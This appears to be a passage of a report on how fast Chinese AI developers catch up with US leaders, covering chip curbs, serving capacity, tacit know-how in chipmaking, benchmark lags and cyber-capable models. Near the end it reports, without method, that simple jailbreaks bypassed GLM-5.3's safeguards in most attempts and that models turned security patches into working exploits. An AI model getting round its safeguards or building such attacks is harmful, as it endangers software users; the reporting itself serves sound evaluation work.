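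Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains its models on and prefers overseas suppliers. If it loses overseas computing entirely, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Faisal adds that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, might then not arrive until mid-2027.

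Longer intervals between new models would increase Moonshot's lag even if each model came as close to the frontier as before, because the lag grows every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. From there, the lag would grow to about eight months just before the next model if new models came every six months, and to about 14 months if they came every twelve. Smaller updates in between, such as K3.1 Pro itself, would reduce the lag.

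Moonshot's forecast comes from unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access. The government could grant some licences, and much depends on how it interprets "significant". Followers are also moving to Chinese chips. MiniMax said in August that it would soon have a large cluster of them, and Z.ai is using more of them for inference. In July, Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion (roughly $4 billion) from investors, partly for computing infrastructure. That is nearly ten times its total cost of sales and research spending in the first half of the year, so in the near future Z.ai may have more trouble getting chips than money.

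The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a U.S. rule that suddenly restricted the methods Chinese developers have long used to access chips. They trained their current models before the rule existed, so their next few releases will be a better test of its effect.

### Cheap runs and outside hosts

The prices of followers' models suggest much less of a problem. AISI calculated what its cyber tests would cost at each developer's advertised prices:

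| Test | Claude model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

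For the price of one network attack with Opus, a customer could buy 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek was 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. The smaller ratio suggests that DeepSeek used about 1.6 times as many tokens for the same work, if the two kinds of test had a similar mix of tokens read and written. But in the network attacks, DeepSeek did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

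A developer's price per run doesn't show its capacity, which is how many runs it can carry out at once. Suppose a developer charges $1.19 a run and has enough chips for 1,000 runs at a time. If 10,000 customers want a run now, most of them have to wait, or the developer raises the price until enough of them give up. Moonshot closed its subscriptions and Z.ai raised its prices, and customers couldn't have predicted either change from the company's earlier price list.

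Prices also depend on how much profit a company takes. Z.ai's cloud business lost a little money in the first half of 2025 but had a gross margin of about 25% a year later. Anthropic's overall margin was about 40% in 2025. If those margins applied to AISI's network runs, the $85 run would cost Anthropic about $51 to provide and the $46 run would cost Z.ai about $35. Anthropic would then spend about 1.5 times as much on compute for its run as Z.ai, although its price is 1.8 times as high.

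Outside hosts are a better answer to the shortage. Anyone with suitable chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, and AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro through such hosts. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when it closed the model to new subscribers. Once it published them, an American cloud company could serve K3 from chips that Moonshot could not have bought. The November rule should not prevent this, because its licence requirement for data centres depends on where the company using the computing power is based.

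Customers of an open-weight model can potentially use all the chips that hosts are willing to devote to it. The follower benefits much less, because the hosts collect the payments and see how people use the model, and the follower still has to find chips for its own research. A follower that keeps its best model closed to protect its income gives up the extra capacity.

### Which capabilities does a shortage take away?

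A follower with too few chips can still show that its model can do something difficult. In the worked example, a team of 1,000 agents working on one problem would use less than 0.2% of the follower's capacity. A developer can also run every question of a benchmark at maximum effort. For these purposes, a follower with an equally good model is as capable as the leader, at least until a problem needs a large share of the follower's chips.

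Offering the same quality to everybody is much harder. If the follower in the example makes ten attempts at every request, it can handle only a tenth as many requests at a time. It could give 100 agents each to 6,000 business customers, while the leader could serve 20,000 this way. The difference would matter to a government or large company that wanted to check all its software for flaws at short notice, even if the two models found the same flaws in any one program.

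A shortage of computing power hurts the follower's next model most. Reinforcement learning requires the current model to make millions of attempts at tasks, and AI agents that help with research need the same chips. Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a small part of developers' research compute, so a developer with too few chips has to drop experiments as well as train more slowly. Outside hosts can serve the developer's customers, but they don't run its experiments.

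Capacity is also harder to copy than the other capabilities in one respect, because knowing how a leader serves its model does not give a follower more chips. Followers can get more from the chips they have. Z.ai cut the cost of a token by 80%, so the same spending produces five times as many tokens. But leaders are looking for the same savings, and if they find them at the same rate, the difference in capacity stays as large as the difference in chips.

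## What does chipmaking teach about know-how that is hard to copy?

Textbooks explain the physics of advanced chips, but the chips that followers lack come from very few factories. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors, and all three need machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Their lead has lasted because only part of what a chipmaker knows is written down. Training an AI model takes similar know-how, but the results are easier for followers to obtain.

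### Why the recipe is not enough

A factory builds chips on a silicon wafer in hundreds of steps. Machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch material away and add new layers. A speck of dust or a slight misalignment at any step can ruin a chip, and the fault may not show up until weeks later.

Engineers call the share of chips that work the yield. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has AD defects on average. The chance that it has none is:

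Y = e^(−AD)

With one defect per square centimetre, 37% of 1 cm² chips work. Cutting defects to 0.1 per square centimetre raises the yield to 90%, so the same wafers produce about two and a half times as many working chips. The effect is greater for large chips. At 8 cm², about the size of the largest AI processors, 45% of chips would work at the lower defect density and about one in 3,000 at the higher. Real yields are somewhat higher because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits.

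Defects also add up over the steps. If each of 500 steps leaves an average of 0.002 defects per square centimetre, the total is one defect per square centimetre. To cut that to 0.1, the factory has to make the average step ten times cleaner. Engineers do this by running many wafers, tracing failures to particular steps and adjusting those steps, so yield improves with volume. A newcomer with the right recipe but few customers learns slowly and has few working chips to sell in the meantime.

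### Intel's copies of its own factories

Intel was once a follower in manufacturing. By 1985 its weakness in production threatened its survival against Japanese rivals, according to the historian Lécuyer. It adopted Japanese equipment and methods, standardised its factories and caught up with them by the early 1990s.

Part of the reform was a method called Copy Exactly, in which Intel perfects a process in one factory and then duplicates it in the others. In earlier generations, engineers could change several things during a transfer and still work out what had gone wrong, because there were few variables. McDonald explains in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* that finding the cause of a problem became harder when features shrank to one micron. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) found that engineers' uncontrolled improvements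 could limit output at that stage.

Intel therefore stopped its factories from improving the recipe locally. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader recalls putting the policy to a vote of 21 people and giving himself 22 votes. Every factory got the same equipment, recipe, air conditioning, tiles and paint.

When Intel copied its own process from one factory to another, it had the documents, the machines and the original engineers. It still copied details that probably didn't matter, because it couldn't be sure which ones did. Copying them also kept its factories uniform, which made it easy to move products between them. A rival that wanted to copy the process would have seen almost none of these details.

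### Engineers who changed employers

If much of the know-how is in people's heads, a follower should gain by hiring those people. The best-known case is Liang Mong-song, who spent nearly 20 years at TSMC and helped develop its process for FinFETs, transistors built around a thin upright fin of silicon. AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules* reports that he left in 2009, after TSMC passed him over for promotion, and later became a technology chief at Samsung.

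TSMC sued after successive generations of Samsung's chips came to resemble its own. Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang, a former TSMC executive, from working for Samsung until the end of 2015 and from disclosing TSMC's secrets, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). He helped Samsung overtake TSMC in 14-nanometre chips, according to a forum post, SemiWiki's *Darth Vader in semiconductor industry*.

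According to Lien and Shen's *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, Liang joined SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that wanted to start producing FinFETs, in October 2017. SMIC then went from 14 to 7 nanometres in two years. TSMC took three years to make a similar step, and Samsung took five, including a 10-nanometre generation in between, according to eeNews Europe's *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights*.

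The timing suggests that one experienced person can save a follower years, but it doesn't show how much of the progress was due to Liang, because Samsung and SMIC already had factories, suppliers and large engineering teams. SMIC could also study TSMC's finished chips, and TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* found similarities between SMIC's process and TSMC's.

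### SMIC's chips without the newest machines

The most advanced factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up fine patterns in several passes. TSMC and Intel had already made 7-nanometre chips without EUV, though production took longer and yields were probably lower, according to TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*.

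SMIC has since gone further. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process. The chip has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses EUV. Its finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's latest processors.

Ahmad and Wagner call that last comparison true but cherry-picked, and it has the same weakness as a single benchmark score. The fastest core on Huawei's chip draws 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core does 20% more work than that core while drawing 1 watt, which makes it 5.4 times as efficient. The difference comes from both TSMC's newer processes and Apple's better design.

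A teardown also can't show the yield, which is the share of chips that work. For a chip the size of Huawei's, about 1.4 cm², the yield would fall from 87% to 66% if SMIC's extra passes raised the defect density from 0.1 to 0.3 defects per cm². The actual figures are secret, so outsiders know that SMIC can make these chips but not what each working chip costs.

SMIC's know-how is now spreading inside China. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong. A company that is willing or required to share its know-how can pass on much that a rival would otherwise have to rediscover.

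### China's own EUV machine

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and factories began selling chips made with the technology in 2019. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a Chinese prototype that a team including former ASML engineers completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. People close to the project said it would have been nearly impossible without those engineers. About 100 recent graduates also take apart and reassemble parts from ASML's machines while cameras film their desks.

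The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The main obstacle was precision mirrors, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

News since then gives little sign that a commercial machine is near. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

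ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that China's advanced chipmaking is 10 to 15 years behind because it lacks EUV, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He named optics, light sources, precise control and stable long-term operation as the real barriers. Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip business, called 15 years a reasonable estimate for a Chinese EUV machine, though he said progress was hard to judge, according to 권's *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과* (2026).

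By Rohmund's estimate, China would need about 16 years from its first prototype, nearly as long as the 18 ASML took. By the insiders' estimate, it would need five, so copying would have saved most of the time. Both sides have reasons to skew their forecasts. The insiders work on a prestige project, while ASML and Zeiss oppose tighter export controls, which look less necessary if China is far behind.

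Recent progress in China has already raised doubts about one forecast for the older DUV machines. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to produce advanced DUV machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later, a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun production, with deliveries due this year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The forecast could still prove right about scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

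### Knowledge that documents leave out

Social scientists distinguish tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice or by working beside an expert, from explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, so if every designer stopped work and trained no successor, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. If so, followers can copy documents easily but must re-create the tacit knowledge, and there is no reason in principle why that should be easier than creating it was.

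The historical evidence on nuclear weapons, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, mostly fits the idea that know-how is hard to copy. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 43 people, and less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy but needed four years to build its copy, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and it needed five years to build its bomb. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needs about five years to become useful, and one had tried and failed to write a textbook of the craft.

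MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these delays have other possible causes. Almost every country had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also lists money and institutions able to manage large construction projects among the requirements. Some designers may have emphasised their judgement to help defend nuclear tests against a proposed ban, although colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge matters. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the United States did.

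An American experiment in the 1960s is more direct counter-evidence. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. They did not have to build it, though, and most of the trouble in the national programmes came from engineering and production. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to matter more for making a complicated thing reliably than for designing it, as SMIC's experience also suggests.

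### Does training a model resemble running a factory?

AI developers have know-how they don't publish. The K2 Team found that a coding specialist does better if it starts from a mathematics specialist. Intel's engineers had trouble with the same kind of interaction between steps. Failed and exploratory runs are expensive too, since final training runs use only a minority of research compute. Anthropic redacted its methods from METR's report, so it evidently thinks they would help competitors.

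In other respects, an AI model is much easier to copy:

| | Chip factory | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a rival's product | A teardown shows dimensions but not how to reach a good yield | A follower can train on the answers |
| Making another copy | Takes a new factory, with machines and suppliers | Copying the weights costs almost nothing and gives an identical model |
| Recovering from a mistake | A ruined wafer is lost | Developers can return to a saved version of the model |
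| Testing a change | A wafer can take weeks to finish | Small models give quick but imperfect predictions |
| Moving the recipe | Engineers need a factory at their new employer | A few people can rebuild it on rented chips |

Intel duplicated its factories down to the paint so that each would produce the same chips. Copying a model's weights takes no such effort, so Cursor could build on the work Moonshot had put into Kimi K2.5. This helps followers only when a developer releases its weights or someone steals them, and the American leaders keep their best weights private. Followers also can't learn from the weights how to train the next model, just as they can't learn to run a factory by owning a chip. But they can improve copied weights with further training, which they can't do with a finished chip.

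The clearest difference is in how long followers have taken. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, every later nuclear programme seems to have taken longer than the first. AI followers usually match a leader's overall scores within months, and RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 after seven months' work from a conference outline. If AlphaFold 2 had depended mostly on tacit knowledge, an outline should have helped even an experienced group like RoseTTAFold's much less.

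### The AI capabilities most like process know-how

Coding, contest mathematics and writing fast code for chips differ greatly from a manufacturing process because a program can check the work. A follower can therefore find its own way to a good result without knowing how the leader got there. The same is true of ordinary office work wherever somebody can write a reliable grader.

Research judgement is much closer to chipmaking know-how. Like weapons designers, AI researchers learn which ideas to trust from years of experiments, and followers can't yet learn this from the leaders' models. Keeping a very large training run stable probably depends on similar know-how, because some problems appear only at full size. In both cases, a follower would probably gain more by hiring a few experienced people than by collecting millions of model answers. The Liang case suggests that such a lead could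 shrink quickly, particularly because an AI researcher's new employer doesn't need a factory.

Some capabilities are only partly hard to copy. Resisting new attacks takes experienced staff who keep finding and fixing weaknesses, much as chip engineers do with defects, but a developer can block known jailbreaks without such staff. Learning from users improves with volume, as yield learning does, though a modest number of users may be enough for common requests.

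Serving capacity depends on chips, and the factories and lithography machines that make them took decades to perfect. Serving capacity may be the part of a leader's position that takes Chinese developers longest to copy, even if they learn everything the leader knows about training.

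## Do costly capabilities stay costly to copy?

Chipmakers have kept their leads for decades, but AI abilities usually become cheap soon after they appear. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Followers aren't necessarily catching up, because the leaders add new abilities while followers copy the old ones.

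### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning looked like a big advantage when OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on Raschka's general index 130 days later, and Epoch AI described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

R1 did not match o1 everywhere. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found R1 12.1 points behind on their own set of reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. On WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview after eleven months. The time followers took to copy the same breakthrough therefore ranged from four months to more than eleven, depending on the measure.

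Few people seem to have relied on the copy, R1, either. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for economically valuable work, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

### SemiAnalysis's three periods

Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because developers improve on each benchmark until it no longer distinguishes between models. They divided the history into three periods and chose new benchmarks for each. For each benchmark, they set the best score in the period to 100, scaled the other models' scores to it, and then averaged the benchmarks with equal weight. For example, if the best model scored 80% on a benchmark, a model that scored 60% would get 75 points.

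| Period | Benchmarks include | First leader | Follower that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | School mathematics, short programs, trivia, multiple-choice questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | Updated R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
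| Agentic, since 2025 | The same | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The agentic period has two rows because most experts date it from Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on these tests. The 17-month figure follows from the study's main finding that the time to catch up halves with each period. It also fits the dates of the two models, March 2023 and July 2024.

Three periods are not many for a trend, and the catch-up time fell by less than half between the last two. The agentic catch-up took 56% to 71% as long as the one before.

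Followers also started with a smaller gap to close. When Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023, it scored 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models took a year to catch up. R1 started 12.1 points behind o1, and its update closed the gap in about four months. In both cases, the gap shrank by roughly three points a month. The scales differ between periods, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests the second catch-up was shorter mainly because a good follower appeared sooner.

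Leaders have sped up as well. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average time between leaders' releases fell from 213 days in the first period to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Followers therefore took about two of the leaders' release intervals to catch up on reasoning, and three to four to catch up on agentic capabilities. By the time GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2, Claude Fable 5 had been out for a week. Interconnects calls this "perpetual catch-up", in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

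Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the study's agentic tests, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They give two reasons: Anthropic has built better products around its model, and developers can raise their public benchmark scores by training in environments that closely resemble the tests. Their preference is a good reason to treat 4.8 to 6 months as the time needed to match the scores. Matching the whole product probably takes longer.

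### Is the lag shrinking or growing?

Other series of measurements disagree about the direction.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking skills | 6–10 months, releases of January–September 2025 | 4–7 months, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Shorter |
| Raschka, general index | 130 days, R1 | 64 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Shorter |
| Epoch AI, ECI | 3 months, average for January 2023–October 2025 | 4 months, average for January–May 2026 | Longer |
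| WeirdML's team, held-out tests | Shortest around January 2025 | 8–10 months in 2026 | Longer |

CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also showed the American lead growing, to about eight months. But a single strong release, GLM-5.2, interrupted that trend in July, when CAISI matched it to a model only about six months older.

Whether lags seem to be growing or shrinking depends on where the series starts. R1's lag was about 130 days in both Raschka's calculation and the WeirdML team's. The WeirdML team's lags were shortest around then, so they seem to grow afterward. In Raschka's series, R1's lag is a high point, so later lags seem to shrink. But Raschka also gives a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out before R1. If the series starts there, the lags for the main releases are 71, 130, 95 and 64 days, which show no clear trend.

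The increase in Epoch AI's estimated lag from three months to four may be mostly noise. The average gap in points rose only from about 7 to 8, and the 90% range for the newer figure is 7 to 11. The older figure is an average over almost three years, so it hides any rise or fall within that period. If Epoch AI counted a follower as caught up only when its estimated score was strictly higher, the 2026 lag would be six months instead of four. Comparing that with the older three months would make the lag appear to have doubled, but two of the three added months would come from the change of rule.

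The choice of tests can reverse the forecast. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI.

As a benchmark becomes saturated, the leaders run out of room to improve and followers get closer to them. The gap widens again when testers switch to harder problems, as happened within days in October. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to narrow the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from 12 points to 3. On launch day, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Four days later, Artificial Analysis revised its index and the gap was 12 points again. It was still 11 to 12 points in early December, according to *Moonshot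 AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The overall lag has most likely moved up and down for two years without a lasting trend. Cybersecurity may be an exception, since AISI measured a shortening lag there with its own tests and followers had begun working on it.

### When would followers match Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test than most models because several people predicted when followers would match it. Anthropic released it to selected users on 7 April 2026, and it was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index.

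Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media UK. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie was more confident, telling Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, reports that the promise was about Z.ai's own GLM models.

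Scaling01 made the most precise forecasts in July, by extending trends in the ECI to Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161:

| Trend | Expected date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

AISI was more cautious, warning that the shorter lag it found did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

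### What followers had achieved by December

In cybersecurity, Z.ai was the first to come close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with GLM-5.3, which was available by late August. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. A month later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

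According to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but did not match it. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting a close result, because that supports its warnings about rivals that release such models openly.

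Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is where the cyber frontier was six to seven months earlier. This doesn't settle the matter, because that point falls around Mythos Preview's launch if we count back from his October article, but in January or February, before the launch, if we count back from late August.

Even coming close by then was earlier than the old trend would suggest. If the frontier had taken seven more months to reach Mythos Preview, followers trailing by the four to seven months that AISI usually finds would have matched it between about March and June 2027. Z.ai's decision to concentrate on cybersecurity probably explains much of the difference.

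Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best candidate for a follower model that has matched Mythos Preview in general ability. Moonshot began selling access to it 199 days after Mythos Preview's restricted launch, about two weeks before the start of scaling01's 90% range for Moonshot. It outscores Fable 5, which is nearly as strong as Mythos Preview, on Raschka's index.

The forecast was about the ECI, though, and Raschka's index may rate Moonshot's models higher than the ECI does. It placed Kimi K3 level with GPT-5.5, which has an ECI of 158.2, while scaling01's preliminary ECI for K3 was 155.5. If the gap is similar for K3.1 Pro, its ECI could still fall slightly short of 161. The mid-2026 forecasts therefore look about right or a little too slow, but scoring them properly requires an ECI result for K3.1 Pro.

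### A gap that lasted a year

GLM-5.3 lacked Mythos Preview's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's own safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of these techniques worked on the Claude models with their safeguards on. A year earlier, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's updated R1 was easy to jailbreak. The tests differ too much to measure progress, but followers' safeguards were plainly still weak.

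Followers thus came close to matching a leader's attacking skill within months but did not close a much older gap in jailbreak resistance. They have given jailbreak resistance low priority, so how long a capability goes uncopied seems to depend partly on whether followers' customers want it.

### What withholding a model changes

Delaying a release shortens the measured lag even if the follower is no closer to the leader. But if the follower needed the public model's answers for training, its own model will also be late, so the delay helps the leader somewhat.

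Epoch AI says its estimate probably understates the true gap, because the leaders do not always release their best models and the ECI covers only models with enough public results. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the apparent gap in April at under two months and the true gap at about six, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February.

But release delays don't explain why catch-up times have fallen since the first period. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Even if Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, Fable 5 reached the public only 114 days later.

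Withholding Mythos Preview did little to stop another leading developer from matching it. OpenAI was already finalising a similar model in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview and matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Z.ai needed a few months longer. The delay was still useful, because the users selected for access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the meantime, according to Fasano and colleagues.

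### What could lengthen or shorten the lag next

The leaders' defences against distillation may already have slowed followers. 佘 describes a lull of more than two months after Kimi K3, when Chinese developers released mostly small, fast models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept launching flagship models. The leaders had tightened their defences around that time, and some observers took the lull as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying.

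佘 considers K3.1 Pro a direct counterexample because Moonshot improved its model despite the new defences. This weakens the strongest version of the claim. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so Moonshot has not yet shown that it can build its next large model as quickly without the leaders' answers. The wait was also fairly normal for Moonshot, which announced K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. The announcement of K3 had come 87 days after the release of Kimi K2.6.

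American chip rules are probably a greater obstacle than we can judge from the followers' current models, which predate the rules. AI that speeds up research could also lengthen the lag if leaders keep their best research models to themselves. Measurements of past lags would be slow to show either effect.

However, followers now have better models to learn from. They can use each other's open-weight models for strict distillation, which they can't do with Claude or GPT. Blocking Moonshot's access to Claude doesn't stop another developer from learning from Kimi K3. Followers can also generate more of their own training environments as their models improve. Chinese chips may replace part of the computing power they can no longer rent abroad.

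These advantages help most with skills that a developer can add to an existing model and check automatically. They help less when a leader's gain comes from training a much larger model. Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, according to scaling01, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. If the rumour is right, Moonshot and Z.ai came close to matching Mythos with much smaller models, which suggests that better training can make up for some of the difference in size. Followers will probably keep copying checkable skills within months. The next jump that depends on scale could take Chinese developers longer to match than Mythos Preview did, because they will have less access to American chips for training.
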